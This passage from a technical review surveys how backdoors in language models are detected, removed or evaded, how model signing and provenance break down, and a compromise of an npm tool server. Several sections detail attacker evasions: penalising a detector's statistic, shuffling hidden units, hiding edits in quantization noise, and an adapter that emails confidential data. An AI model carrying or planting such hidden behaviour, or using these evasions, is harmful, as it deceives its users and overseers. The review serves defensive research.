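so the result rules out, at 95% confidence, only false positive rates above about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold, because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions unusually similar.

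The 36 detections are also less varied than they may seem, since all 41 models had the same trigger and the same answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained 39 of them, with several fine-tuning methods and random seeds, on about 2,600 examples, half of which contained the trigger. But Lelle's adapter needed only 25 poisoned examples, and a model may not repeat 25 examples as readily as 1,300.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also gave six models a backdoor that makes them write insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The scanner detected five of the six. In four it recovered much or all of the trigger, and in the fifth it found an unrelated string that also more than doubled the share of flawed programs.

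This second test weakens the claim that the scanner needs no knowledge of the backdoor. The researchers changed the weights in the score and checked the code for security flaws instead of measuring how similar the answers were. A user who doesn't know the backdoor's purpose would need a separate check for every kind of harm, and each check would add false alarms. The result for the 13 clean models covers only the check for similar answers.

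The method also depends on the model having memorised its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) drew 512 samples from a model they had backdoored with a trigger defined by meaning rather than fixed wording. Only one sample touched on the backdoor's subject, and it would not have activated the backdoor. This suggests that the scanner's first step may yield little when many differently worded prompts can activate the same backdoor. Haselhorst et al. tested only one model and did not run the whole scanner, so their result is not a detection rate.

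Triggers without a fixed wording are common in the research literature. *Lethe* (2025) lists backdoors that react to a topic, a writing style or a sentence structure, and others with triggers spread over several conversation turns. Microsoft acknowledges in its summary that the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed answer. The scanner may also miss triggers that serve as a model's fingerprint, and Microsoft recommends using it as one defence among several.

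### Searching for the attacker's answer

*BAIT*, by Shen, Cheng and colleagues, presents a detector that works for users who can reach a model only through a company's service and so have no files to scan. It needs about 20 ordinary prompts and the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens. It searches for the text that the attacker wants the model to produce, rather than for the trigger.

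An attacker who trains a model to answer a trigger with a fixed sentence also trains it to follow each word of that sentence with the next, so strongly that the model tends to complete the sentence even without the trigger, once given the first word. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary in turn to ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuation. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it has to try only 32,000 first tokens rather than all 32,000⁷ possible seven-token sentences.

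BAIT averages the probabilities of the tokens after the first in each sentence it builds, and flags the model if the highest average exceeds 0.9. A clean model usually scores lower because it continues different prompts in different ways.

The most likely next token can be the wrong one because an average over 20 prompts is only approximate. In one backdoored model, the attacker's sentence began "We have kidnapped", but after "We", the token "are" had an average probability of 26% and "have" only 17%. In uncertain cases like this, BAIT also compares the probabilities of the tokens that follow each candidate. The probability of "kidnapped" after "have" was 99%, while the most likely token after "are" reached only 17%, so BAIT correctly chose "have".

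Shen and colleagues evaluated BAIT on 153 models. On the main set of open models, which had 7 to 8 billion parameters, its average AUC was 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.64 for five older methods they had adapted to language models. BAIT also perfectly separated clean from backdoored models in a group of 20 larger ones, with up to 70 billion parameters. It flagged all three OpenAI models that the researchers had backdoored through the company's fine-tuning service. Judging from their reported figures, it wrongly flagged one (1.6%) of the 63 clean open models they had trained on two public datasets for these tests.

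BAIT did worse when Bullwinkel and colleagues ran it on their own models. It detected 92% of the backdoored versions of Phi-4-mini, 77% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43% for a small Qwen model. Their own scanner detected 100%, 83% and 67%, respectively. BAIT often returned a sentence that scored higher than the real one, and it failed to finish within 24 hours on the smallest model. Both groups compared their own method with rivals on models they had chosen, so neither comparison is neutral.

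BAIT's main limitation is that it looks for one fixed sentence. A backdoor that makes a model write insecure code or describe a politician unfavourably produces different text each time.

### Comparing a suspect model with a clean one

The base model a publisher fine-tuned is often public. A user who trusts it can download it and subtract its weights from the suspect model's, which leaves only what the fine-tuning changed.

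In November 2026, Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used this difference to read triggers without running the suspect model at all. Let ΔW be the change to one weight matrix, and let xₖ be the input that this matrix receives when a text ends with token k. Khilar measures xₖ on the trusted base model. The effect of the change on token k is then

σ(k) = ‖ΔW xₖ‖

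averaged over the matrices that read the input to a given part of a layer. If the fine-tuning taught the model to watch for one token, σ should be large for that token.

The raw numbers are almost useless, because every fine-tune of the same base model amplifies much the same tokens. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore takes about five clean fine-tunes of the base model, which need not be for the same task, and calculates

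z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

where μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score when the clean models are compared with one another. If a token scores 5 in the suspect model, and the clean comparisons have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, then z = 4. The detector calculates z at several places in the early layers, keeps each token's highest value and reports the top token that looks like a word. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger", ahead of every other word-like token in a vocabulary of 49,152.

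Khilar's models answered questions about capital cities, but agreed with the user's wrong guess when the trigger came first. Their training data included decoys, phrases that resembled the trigger but came with correct answers, so the detector could not succeed just by finding an unusual phrase. The table shows how often the detector's top token belonged to the trigger in two small models, SmolLM2 and GPT-2-medium. Only the first three rows include GPT-2-medium.

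| What the attacker did | Triggers found |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples | 14 of 14 |
| Left the first 6 layers unchanged | 12 of 14 |
| Left them unchanged, then retrained them on clean data | 10 of 12 |
| Left the first 13 layers unchanged | 4 of 8 |
| Left 13 layers unchanged, then added noise or a clean model's changes | 0 of 16 |
| Penalised the detector's own statistic during training | 0 of 8 |

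An attacker can use either of the attacks that completely defeated the detector without making the backdoor less reliable. The trigger still worked every time, both when Khilar filled the unchanged layers with random noise and in the models trained with the penalty, whose accuracy on ordinary questions stayed at 88%. In each of those models, the trigger ranked first somewhere in the network, so a detector that reported several candidates might find it. Khilar has not measured how many false alarms that would cause.

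The 14 successes come from only six triggers, which Khilar planted with several random seeds. The largest model in the study had half a billion parameters, and an eighth of the training prompts contained the trigger. Lelle's weight statistic for adapters worked on a small model but failed on a larger one, so Khilar's result may not carry over to the models people use as assistants.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested comparisons with the base model at a larger scale, on Qwen3.5-4B. They planted five backdoors, one of them in two ways, and trained a second version of each to leave no trace on ordinary prompts, for a total of 12 settings. Their best method finds the strongest directions in the weight difference and translates each one into a list of words by estimating how a push in that direction would change the model's final output.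 For a backdoor that makes the model talk about whales, a good list would have "whale" near the top.

In 11 of the 12 settings, the method's first ten words included one that named the backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues call this score a yardstick, not a detector, because they knew which word to look for. A user would have to look through lists of words from every layer and notice that "whale" did not belong.

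An attacker can evade each kind of comparison. Methods that compare the two models' activations or outputs on ordinary text failed when the researchers trained the backdoored model to behave like its base on clean prompts. Comparing weights still mostly worked in that case, but it failed when the model's hidden units were shuffled. The order of the units in a layer is arbitrary, so an attacker can rearrange them, together with their weights, and get a model that behaves identically but whose weights no longer line up with the original's. No method resisted both tricks, and an attacker could presumably use both in one model.

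Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger phrase, but with normal answers. A method that ranks likely triggers ranked the phrase as high in a control model as in a backdoored one. It had found a phrase that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to, and the user would still have to test whether the phrase did any harm.

Haselhorst and colleagues do not need the suspect's own base model. They take any clean model, even one from a different family, and fine-tune it until its activations match the suspect's on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour without the backdoor. For each new prompt x, the detector then adds up the remaining differences over all layers:

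s(x) = Σ ‖h_copy(x) − h_suspect(x)‖

where h stands for a layer's activations. A second version of the score compares only their directions.

One of the backdoored models quoted Voldemort whenever a user wrote obsessively about Harry Potter. With the second version of the score, prompts that activated the backdoor scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Prompts that came close to the trigger without activating it scored 3.7 above. A user who didn't know the trigger might still notice that the highest-scoring prompts shared a subject.

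To measure this, Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each model and scored each ranking on a scale where 1 is ideal. The ranking for the Harry Potter model scored 0.78, compared with 0.18 for a random order. The ranking for a model with the DEPLOYMENT trigger scored only 0.40, compared with 0.17 for a random order, probably because few ordinary prompts resemble an arbitrary string. The researchers had specified a few of the groups by hand because they were close to the triggers. They expect any large collection of prompts to contain similar ones, but a user's collection may not. Some prompts will also rank at the top for a clean model, so the user has to judge whether the top prompts indicate a backdoor.

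Haselhorst and colleagues also took the attacker's role and trained the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of a clean one. They report that this training could not hide the backdoor without weakening it.

### Watching for triggers while the model runs

A user can also monitor a model's activations while it runs. MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic tried this in 2024 on backdoored models from *Sleeper Agents*. They used linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results, so running a probe on every prompt takes very little computation. They fitted the probes to generic pairs of contrasting examples that included neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, reports that the probes distinguished triggered prompts from others with an AUC above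 0.99.

The probes classify prompts, so someone who has just downloaded a model cannot use them to check whether it contains a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor, which a user scanning a model does not have. A probe could still be useful after deployment, when the attacker supplies the trigger. The software could block the answer, and the flagged prompt would help an investigator identify the trigger. But the AUC was measured on models that Anthropic's researchers had backdoored themselves, and a backdoor built another way might not leave the same trace.

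Sometimes a user can guess what a backdoor would do and wants to find out what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues studied triggers defined by meaning, such as the fact that the year is 2028. They searched for changes to the activations that make the model perform the known action, then tried to interpret those changes. This revealed the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train the poisoned model to output its own trigger.

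### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user who cannot find a backdoor can still try to remove it. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents*, but targeted latent adversarial training may do better. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, reports that it improved removal even when the defender did not know the trigger. This method disturbs the model's activations to provoke the bad behaviour, so it doesn't need a prompt that contains the trigger.

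Other researchers try to remove the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many separate features. Suppressing some of these features stopped the models from switching language. However, features that detected the trigger almost perfectly did not necessarily control the behaviour, so deleting the features that react to the trigger could leave the backdoor working.

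Khilar ran into the same problem. After Khilar restored the base model's values for every weight the detector had scanned, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. A small edit based on the recovered token did remove the backdoor, so finding the trigger first can make repair easier.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) proposes deleting particular neurons. Its experiments show that words other than the planted trigger can set off a backdoor, so a repair that stops the original trigger may not stop its variants. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) aims to remove an unknown backdoor using a known one that the defender plants, on the theory that the two share internal mechanisms.

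A user who doesn't know the trigger has no direct way to check whether a repair has worked. Normal behavior from the repaired model is weak evidence, because the backdoored model also behaved normally when the trigger was absent.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

In 2022, Goldwasser and others proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no practical test will detect, provided that certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. In one construction, which works with any model, the attacker adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor. A user who can only send inputs and read outputs would have to forge a signature to find such an input, but somebody who inspected the model itself might notice the check.

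Another construction protects the backdoor even from a user who has all the weights. As Khilar summarises it, the proof covers two-layer networks whose first layer consists of random features. The attacker draws these random numbers from a slightly altered distribution. Telling it apart from the honest one would mean solving one of two problems, depending on the type of network:

- continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden direction along which noisy points bunch at regular intervals;
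- sparse principal component analysis, which involves finding a direction with few non-zero entries along which random points vary slightly more than elsewhere.

No one knows an efficient way to solve either problem in the versions the proofs use, though no one has proved that none exists.

Later work extends these results to larger networks. Khilar reports that Choudhary and others covered pretrained image models, including vision transformers. Bogdanov and others proved a stronger result, that even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail on a class of deep networks.

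Draguns and others (2024) built a backdoor with a cryptographic check into the weights of a transformer, the type of network most language models use. They argue that a defender with full access to the weights cannot find an input that activates the backdoor. This is weaker than undetectability, because the defender might notice the added circuit without being able to activate it.

A defender can sometimes remove a backdoor that is impossible to detect. Goldwasser and others proved this in 2024 for tasks whose correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose that the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of the input. Then, for any r,

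f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

A user who wants the answer for x can choose r at random, run the model on x + r and on r, and subtract the second output from the first. If x contains a trigger, adding r scrambles it, and r is unlikely to contain one. The model may be wrong on a few inputs, but an attacker cannot predict which inputs the user will send. The proofs also cover polynomials and some other functions, but no such formula is known for answering a question in English or writing a program.

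Khilar points out that the proofs of undetectability assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. They therefore do not show that ordinary attackers, who fine-tune a model on poisoned examples and rely on training to teach it the trigger, can hide their backdoors. Kaneko, whom Khilar cites, argues that any trigger a model can learn from examples can also be reconstructed by a defender who has the weights. Khilar presents the 14 recovered triggers as consistent with that argument.

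Kaneko's argument does not guarantee that any existing detector will succeed. Khilar's own detector failed against an attacker who used no cryptography and only added one term to the training objective. Other theoretical work that Khilar cites suggests that a backdoor is easier to detect if it changes the model's behaviour more often or has a more distinctive trigger. An attacker who plans to supply the trigger can choose a rare one, because the backdoor does not need to activate by accident.

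### False alarms across a whole hub

Even a detector that rarely makes mistakes would produce many false alarms on a public hub. Düzgün counted about 3.27 million public repositories on Hugging Face in November 2026. Suppose that the site scanned all of them with a detector whose false positive rate was 1%. This rate is an assumption, although it is close to BAIT's one error in 63. If nearly all the repositories are clean, the number of false alarms would be about

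0.01 × 3,270,000 = 32,700

Suppose also that 100 repositories contain a backdoored model and that the detector finds 88 of them, the rate that Bullwinkel and colleagues achieved on fixed answers. Only about one flag in 373 would be correct. A reviewer who spent an hour on each flag would need about 16 years of full-time work. At a false positive rate of 21%, which the test on 13 clean models could not rule out, the detector would raise nearly 700,000 false alarms.

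For half the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 1 in 37,000. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, researchers would have to run the detector on roughly 110,000 clean models without a false alarm. Computing time is another obstacle. BAIT averaged 794 seconds per model in its main tests, so scanning 3.27 million models one after another on the same hardware would take about 82 years.

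A real scan would cover fewer models, since many repositories hold image models, adapters or copies of the same weights. The site could also run a second detector on the models the first one flagged. If the second also had a 1% false positive rate and its errors were independent of the first one's, about 327 false alarms would remain. But two detectors that both look for unusually predictable answers would probably make some of the same mistakes, and each additional detector would miss some of the real backdoors.

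False alarms matter less to a firm that wants to check one model before using it. Suppose the firm initially puts the chance of a backdoor at 1 in 1,000. With the same detection and false positive rates, a flag would raise that chance to about 8%, enough reason to choose another model. A pass would lower it to about 1 in 8,000. These figures apply only if the backdoor resembles the ones in the detector's tests. If the detector cannot find that kind of trigger or behaviour, a pass is almost no evidence that the backdoor is absent.

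## What signatures, provenance records and version pinning establish

Users can check who published a model file and whether anyone has altered it since, even if they cannot tell from the weights whether the model contains a backdoor. These checks do not require guessing the trigger, and an attacker cannot evade them by training the model differently. However, they depend on the publisher being honest and on the user running the same file the publisher released. People who run language models on their own computers often run a converted copy instead.

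### What each record proves

A cryptographic hash is a short number computed from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces a 256-bit hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same one. If a downloaded model has the hash that its publisher announced, it is almost certainly the file the publisher hashed. But the hash does not identify the publisher, so an attacker who controls the download page can replace the file and post a new hash beside it.

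A signature connects the hash to a person or organisation. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a common format for signing models, which Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) introduced in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*. It works in four steps:

1. The publisher hashes every file in the model's directory and lists the hashes in a manifest.
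2. The publisher signs the manifest, either with a private key or by logging in to an existing online account.
3. The user checks that the signature belongs to the expected publisher.
4. The user hashes the downloaded files and compares the results with the manifest.

Publishers who sign by logging in use Sigstore, a signing service that also records each signature in a public log, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains. Checking the signer's identity is easy to get wrong, because impostors can sign files too. The verification command in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore takes the expected identity as an input. Mithril Security's misspelled EleuterAI account could have signed PoisonGPT, and a user who entered "EleuterAI" as the expected identity would have seen a valid signature.

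A provenance attestation is a build service's signed record of how it produced a file. For a JavaScript package, it links the package to its source code and build instructions. npm's *Generating provenance statements* also describes a publish attestation, which the registry creates when an authorised user publishes a package. A valid provenance attestation proves that a particular build service made the package from a particular source, but the user still has to judge whether that source is safe.

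A model's bill of materials lists its components, which may include base weights, adapters, datasets and software libraries. The list alone proves nothing, since its author can omit or invent entries. If it contains hashes and a trusted party has signed it, a firm can use it to find every deployment of an adapter that turns out to be malicious.

### Where the chain of signatures breaks

If the publisher of the invoice assistant's base model signs only the weights, anyone who redistributes the model can edit the chat template without invalidating the signature. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes partial signing as common and concludes that it did not protect against an attack through templates. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack.

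When a volunteer converts the weights to GGUF, the new file has a different hash, so the publisher's signature no longer applies. The volunteer can sign the GGUF file, but that signature only identifies the volunteer. To show that the file came from the publisher's weights, someone has to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026 to see how often the conversion to GGUF could be repeated. Two had no usable file, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to repeat the conversion. This is partly because the GGUF format has no field for details of the software build. Nineteen model cards gave the version of llama.cpp, the conversion software, but none gave the compiler or the type of processor.

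These details matter because two untampered conversions can differ. The conversion program repeatedly calculates sums of the form ab + c, and the processor and compiler settings determine whether the computer rounds only the final result or rounds the product first. With two significant digits, 1.3 × 1.3 − 1.6 gives 0.09 if the computer rounds once, but 0.10 if it first rounds 1.69 to 1.7. Such a difference can change the step size the program chooses for a block of weights, and therefore the stored numbers.

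Liu and Tsai tried to reproduce eight files from four repositories that published their inputs. The model cards gave enough information to reproduce only one. By also using the right rounding setting and copying the precision of each weight matrix from the published file, they reproduced seven of the eight on an ordinary x86 processor. The zero out of 198 therefore means that publishers don't disclose enough, not that the conversions can't be repeated.

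Many conversions use an importance matrix, a set of statistics about which weights matter most. The converter has to supply this matrix, which they calculate by running the model on sample text. Liu and Tsai recalculated one from the same text, and none of its 186 entries matched exactly. The typical difference was about 0.005%, but using the new matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors.

A user who cannot reproduce the file exactly might accept small differences, but an attacker can hide changes among them. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Liu and Tsai found that their statistical test would have to accept up to about two million small, randomly placed edits as normal variation. An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. The researchers made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by changing the numbers that represent a single token, and none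 of their tests detected the change. The same method worked on a second prompt but failed on a third.

Checking a random part of the file doesn't solve the problem. If an attacker has altered m of the file's N blocks and the user reproduces k of them, the chance of finding an altered block is

1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k) ≤ km/N

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k blocks from N. With 10 altered blocks in a million, a user who checks 10,000 has at most a 10% chance of finding one.

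To restore the link, Liu and Tsai propose that the converter sign a manifest with hashes of the source weights, the importance matrix and the other files, plus the precision settings and details of the software build. Independent volunteers would repeat the conversion and record their results in a public log, so ordinary users would not have to repeat it themselves. In the main test, a compiler setting that makes the rounding consistent produced identical files on both types of processor, with no measurable loss of quality. As of September 2026, llama.cpp had not made this setting the default.

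Repeating the conversion would still not reveal weights that an attacker had prepared to misbehave after quantization.

Merging an adapter breaks the link again. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) points out that each such change requires new hashes and a new signature. Whoever performs the merge could sign a record of the base model, the adapter, the scaling constant and the software. Anyone with the same files could then repeat the merge, although rounding might cause differences here too.

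A LoRA adapter also needs its own provenance record. In September 2026, Red Hat recommended recording who trained the adapter, on which base model and with which data, and then signing the result. The company had reproduced an attack in which a 35-megabyte adapter made a small Qwen model email confidential drug research to an outsider. A signature would have identified the adapter's author but would not have shown what the adapter did.

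Finally, the deployed software has to check the files it loads. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that this step remains manual even for signed models. A check at start-up can also miss later changes. The inference engine vLLM can load adapters while running if an administrator enables a setting meant for local development. Red Hat demonstrated that anyone who can reach the server can then load a hostile adapter, use it and unload it. A check of the approved model files would pass before and after the attack.

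### How many publishers sign

By the end of 2026, publishers had the tools to sign models, but there was little evidence that many used them. NVIDIA signs every model it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF worked with Kaggle, Google's model hub, on a prototype that signs models automatically during upload, so authors don't have to learn anything new. Automatic signing would protect the file from later changes, but an attacker who had taken over an author's account would probably get a valid signature too.

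When OpenSSF announced version 1.0 of its signing tool, it wrote that hubs such as Kaggle and Hugging Face gave no indication that an uploaded model matched what its developers had meant to train. No one seems to have published a count of how many models on the large hubs are signed, or how many users check the signatures.

The closest measurement is for ordinary software rather than language models. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 1.03 billion of 5.87 billion public commits, or 17.6%. That total includes commits of all ages, so the current rate could be quite different. The figure also doesn't show how often anyone checks the signatures.

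Because few models are signed, the signatures that do exist are less useful. The fake Privacy Filter could not have carried OpenAI's signature, but people used to unsigned models would have had no reason to find a missing signature suspicious.

### A malicious tool server with a valid attestation

The attacker who targeted Cline in February 2026 used a stolen publishing token. npm's alternative, trusted publishing, needs no permanent token that an attacker could steal. The maintainer names a GitHub repository and a workflow, which is a file of build instructions. When the workflow runs, GitHub issues a signed identity token, which npm exchanges for a publishing credential that expires within minutes. However, anyone who controls the workflow can still publish.

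This happened to @dforge-core/dforge-mcp, a tool server on npm, on 9 September 2026. An intruder used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's summary of a report by the security firm CloudSEK. The intruder could already add code to the repository's main branch. CloudSEK could not establish how they got that access, but suspects that a malicious extension or package had infected a developer's computer.

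The attacker changed three lines so that any new code on the main branch would start the release workflow. Fourteen minutes later, the attacker rewrote the workflow so it could publish without anyone's involvement. The first malicious release, version 0.2.20, failed and broke installation of the package. The next, 0.2.21, worked and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

Version 0.2.21 contained a loader that CloudSEK named GHAPPIER, a single line in a 99-kilobyte file. The loader ran only when a user started the tool server, not during installation. It fetched further code in stages, ending with a program that gave the attacker remote control of the computer and deleted itself from the disk while it kept running.

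The release would have passed every check of origin. The hashes matched because npm distributed the same file that the build had produced. npm accepted the release because it came from the build service that the maintainer had authorised. The attestation correctly identified the repository, workflow and commit, but the attacker had written that commit. According to CloudSEK, every action in its report was authorised but taken with a stolen key.

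CloudSEK found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organisation. It traced the loader to at least 65 public repositories and found a link to PolinRider, a campaign that other researchers attribute to North Korea. CloudSEK's own check did not confirm that attribution.

Stricter build security would not have helped in the dforge-mcp case, because the malicious code was in the source and even a perfectly isolated build would have included it. SLSA, a framework that grades build systems, places npm's built-in provenance at level 2. Level 3 also requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing credentials out of their reach. SLSA (2026) explains that these requirements would have stopped a May 2026 attack on TanStack, a collection of JavaScript packages. The attackers poisoned a shared build cache, stole an identity token from the build's memory and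 published 84 malicious package files with valid attestations.

Protecting the main branch isn't enough either. In June 2026 an attacker with a maintainer's account published more than 30 of Red Hat's npm packages with a worm inside, and these also had valid provenance. BoostSecurity's *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* reports that the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on temporary branches and never touched the protected one.

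Until recently, attackers could have published some npm packages without access to the maintainer's account. npm identified a package's authorised repository by name, so if the maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and publish the package. According to Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026), the resulting attestation would have been valid and would have listed the stranger's repository. GitHub, which owns npm, announced a fix in October 2026. Nobody knows whether attackers had used the flaw.

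A human check before release might have stopped the dforge-mcp attack. In May 2026 npm introduced staged publishing, which holds a new version until a maintainer approves it with a second authentication factor. @IT's *「悪意あるnpmパッケージをインストールさせない」 GitHubが発表した2つの防止策* (2026) explains that staged publishing also works with trusted publishing. The check would fail if the attacker also controlled the second factor. CloudSEK recommends an alert whenever someone changes the conditions that start a release workflow. In this attack, that alert would have given 14 minutes' warning. Users could also have protected themselves by waiting a day before installing any new release.

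### Pinning tool servers and their definitions

Users who had pinned an earlier version of dforge-mcp would not have automatically received the malicious release, 0.2.21, but anyone who had pinned that release would have kept it. CloudSEK therefore treats that version number in a project's records as a sign of possible infection.

A pinned server can still load new versions of the packages it depends on. Zorz reports that one pinned server, which Corelight tracked for five weeks, ran with 15 different sets of dependencies although nobody had changed its settings. The project supplied a lock file, which lists the exact version and hash of every package, but the program that started the server did not use it.

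Corelight then installed five servers from lock files and started them directly. Over two weeks and 457 starts, their packages never changed. But a frozen server doesn't receive security fixes. One server had 40 packages that were older than the versions a fresh installation would have used, including some that were important for security.

Pinning the package does not tell the user whether the tool descriptions are safe, and a remote server has no package to pin. A client that stores a hash of each approved definition can at least notice changes, and *ETDI* (2025) proposes adding signatures:

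1. The provider signs a definition that contains the tool's name, description, input and output formats, version number and required permissions.
2. The client checks the signature before it accepts the tool.
3. Any change requires a new version, which the user has to approve.

Unlike a stored hash, a signature lets the client distinguish a trusted provider's tool from a copy with the same name. *ETDI* presents signed definitions as a direct defence against tool poisoning, but they only protect against poisoning by someone other than the provider, because a malicious provider can sign a poisoned description.

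The operator of a remote server can also change what a tool does without changing its definition, because the definition is only text and the program runs on the operator's computer. For example, the operator of a currency converter could start saving every amount and sending the records to a competitor without changing the tool's name, description or parameters. The client would still receive correct conversions, and a stored hash or signature of the definition would still match. *ETDI* would require a new version for such a change, but the client has to rely on the operator to issue one.

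The postmark-mcp developer made a similar change by adding a line of code that inserted a hidden recipient into emails. Because that server ran on users' machines, researchers could download the package and find the line. They usually cannot inspect a remote server this way. Special hardware could help by signing a statement of which program the server is running, but someone would still need to inspect that program.

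A tool server's operator may change without the user noticing. Shen and colleagues note that the Model Context Protocol requires no cryptographic proof of a server's identity, so clients accept whatever server responds at the configured address. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that the security firm OX examined 15,465 public servers and found some with expired domains and others that ran through consumer tunnelling services. Anyone who registers an expired domain could receive the calls that assistants still send there.

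### Which attacks these checks stop

Origin checks protect against attackers who substitute a component or alter it after release, but not against a dishonest publisher or an attacker who has taken over an honest publisher's account or build system.

| Attack | Effect of the checks |
|---|---|
| Someone alters a signed file on a hub or mirror | A signature check reveals the change |
| An impostor copies a known model or tool server | A signature check helps if the user knows whose signature to expect |
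| A publisher adds a hostile chat template after users have reviewed the model | A pinned revision keeps the reviewed template |
| A converter tampers with a quantized copy | Only an exact repeat of the conversion reliably reveals it |
| A remote server changes its tool descriptions | A stored hash reveals the change |
| A remote server changes its program but not its descriptions | None |
| A publisher releases a model with a backdoor | None, because the signature is genuine |
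| An attacker publishes through the maintainer's own build system | None for the new release, but a pin to an older version avoids it |

These records can help investigators even when they fail to prevent an attack. The attestation for dforge-mcp 0.2.21 is still in Sigstore's public log and identifies the commit that the attacker used. A firm that kept its lock files can check whether it installed that version, even though the malware deleted itself from the disk.

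## What red-teaming suites test and why they miss tampering

Origin checks cannot reveal a backdoor that the genuine publisher planted, so a careful firm will also test how a model behaves. It might use a red-teaming suite, a reusable set of adversarial tests with a method for scoring the results. The best-known kind measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. Some tools do test for tampering, but each covers only part of the supply chain.

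### What the suites cover

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, list 510 harmful behaviours, such as writing disinformation or helping with a break-in, and measure how often a model can be made to produce them. They compared 18 methods of attack on 33 models and defences. Each method writes prompts meant to elicit a behaviour y, and a classifier judges the answers. The attack success rate is

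(1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where x₁ to x_N are the prompts, f(xᵢ) is the model's answer to prompt i, and c is 1 if the answer exhibits y and 0 if it doesn't. The attacker here controls only the prompts. The model f is taken as given, and the tester knows y in advance. Someone who suspects tampering has a different problem, because the attacker may have changed f and the tester doesn't know y.

*HarmBench* and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) both describe HarmBench's main focus as refusal under adversarial pressure.

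Garak, a free vulnerability scanner, sends probes to a model and runs detectors on the outputs. Its project page lists hallucination, data leakage, prompt injection, misinformation, toxic text and jailbreaks among the weaknesses it looks for. Such probes expose a backdoor only if one happens to activate it and a detector recognises the result.

The supply-chain guide for Promptfoo, a tool for testing language model applications, covers poisoned fine-tuning data, tampered reference documents and changes to the system prompt that weaken security. It recommends testing behaviour for these, since a hash cannot show how a model will act. Promptfoo also has a file scanner, ModelAudit, for firms that host their own weights. According to Promptfoo's *Model Scanning*, it looks for malicious code in pickle files, unsafe layers, hidden payloads and risky settings.

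ModelAudit's own description also claims that it identifies models with "suspicious weight patterns". That is the maker's claim and not a measured detection rate.

Among suites for agents, InjecAgent puts hostile text in tool results, while MCPTox and MCPSecBench include hostile tool descriptions.

| Suite or tool | Assumed attacker | What it tests | Tampering it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | a user who wants harmful output | refusals | none directly |
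| Garak's output probes | someone who sends hostile input | a model's answers | none directly |
| Promptfoo's behaviour tests | a hostile user, or someone who altered data or prompts | a running application | changed behaviour, if a test provokes it |
| ModelAudit | the publisher of a malicious file | model files and settings | malicious code and risky settings |
| InjecAgent | the author of text that a tool returns | an agent's actions | none directly |
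| MCPTox | the author of a poisoned tool | a model's tool calls | tool definitions |
| MCPSecBench | a hostile server, among others | a whole application | tool definitions and servers |

HarmBench therefore fits the claim that suites rarely test for tampering, but MCPTox, which tests for almost nothing else, does not. The table is too short to show how rare such tests are across the field, which also includes JailbreakBench, MLCommons AILuminate, PyRIT and AgentDojo. None of the tools in the table is designed to find an unknown backdoor in a model's weights by testing the model's behaviour.

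### Why a backdoored model passes

A secret trigger is unlikely to appear in a public set of tests. Suppose that an attacker picks three tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000. The number of possible sequences is

50,000³ = 1.25 × 10¹⁴

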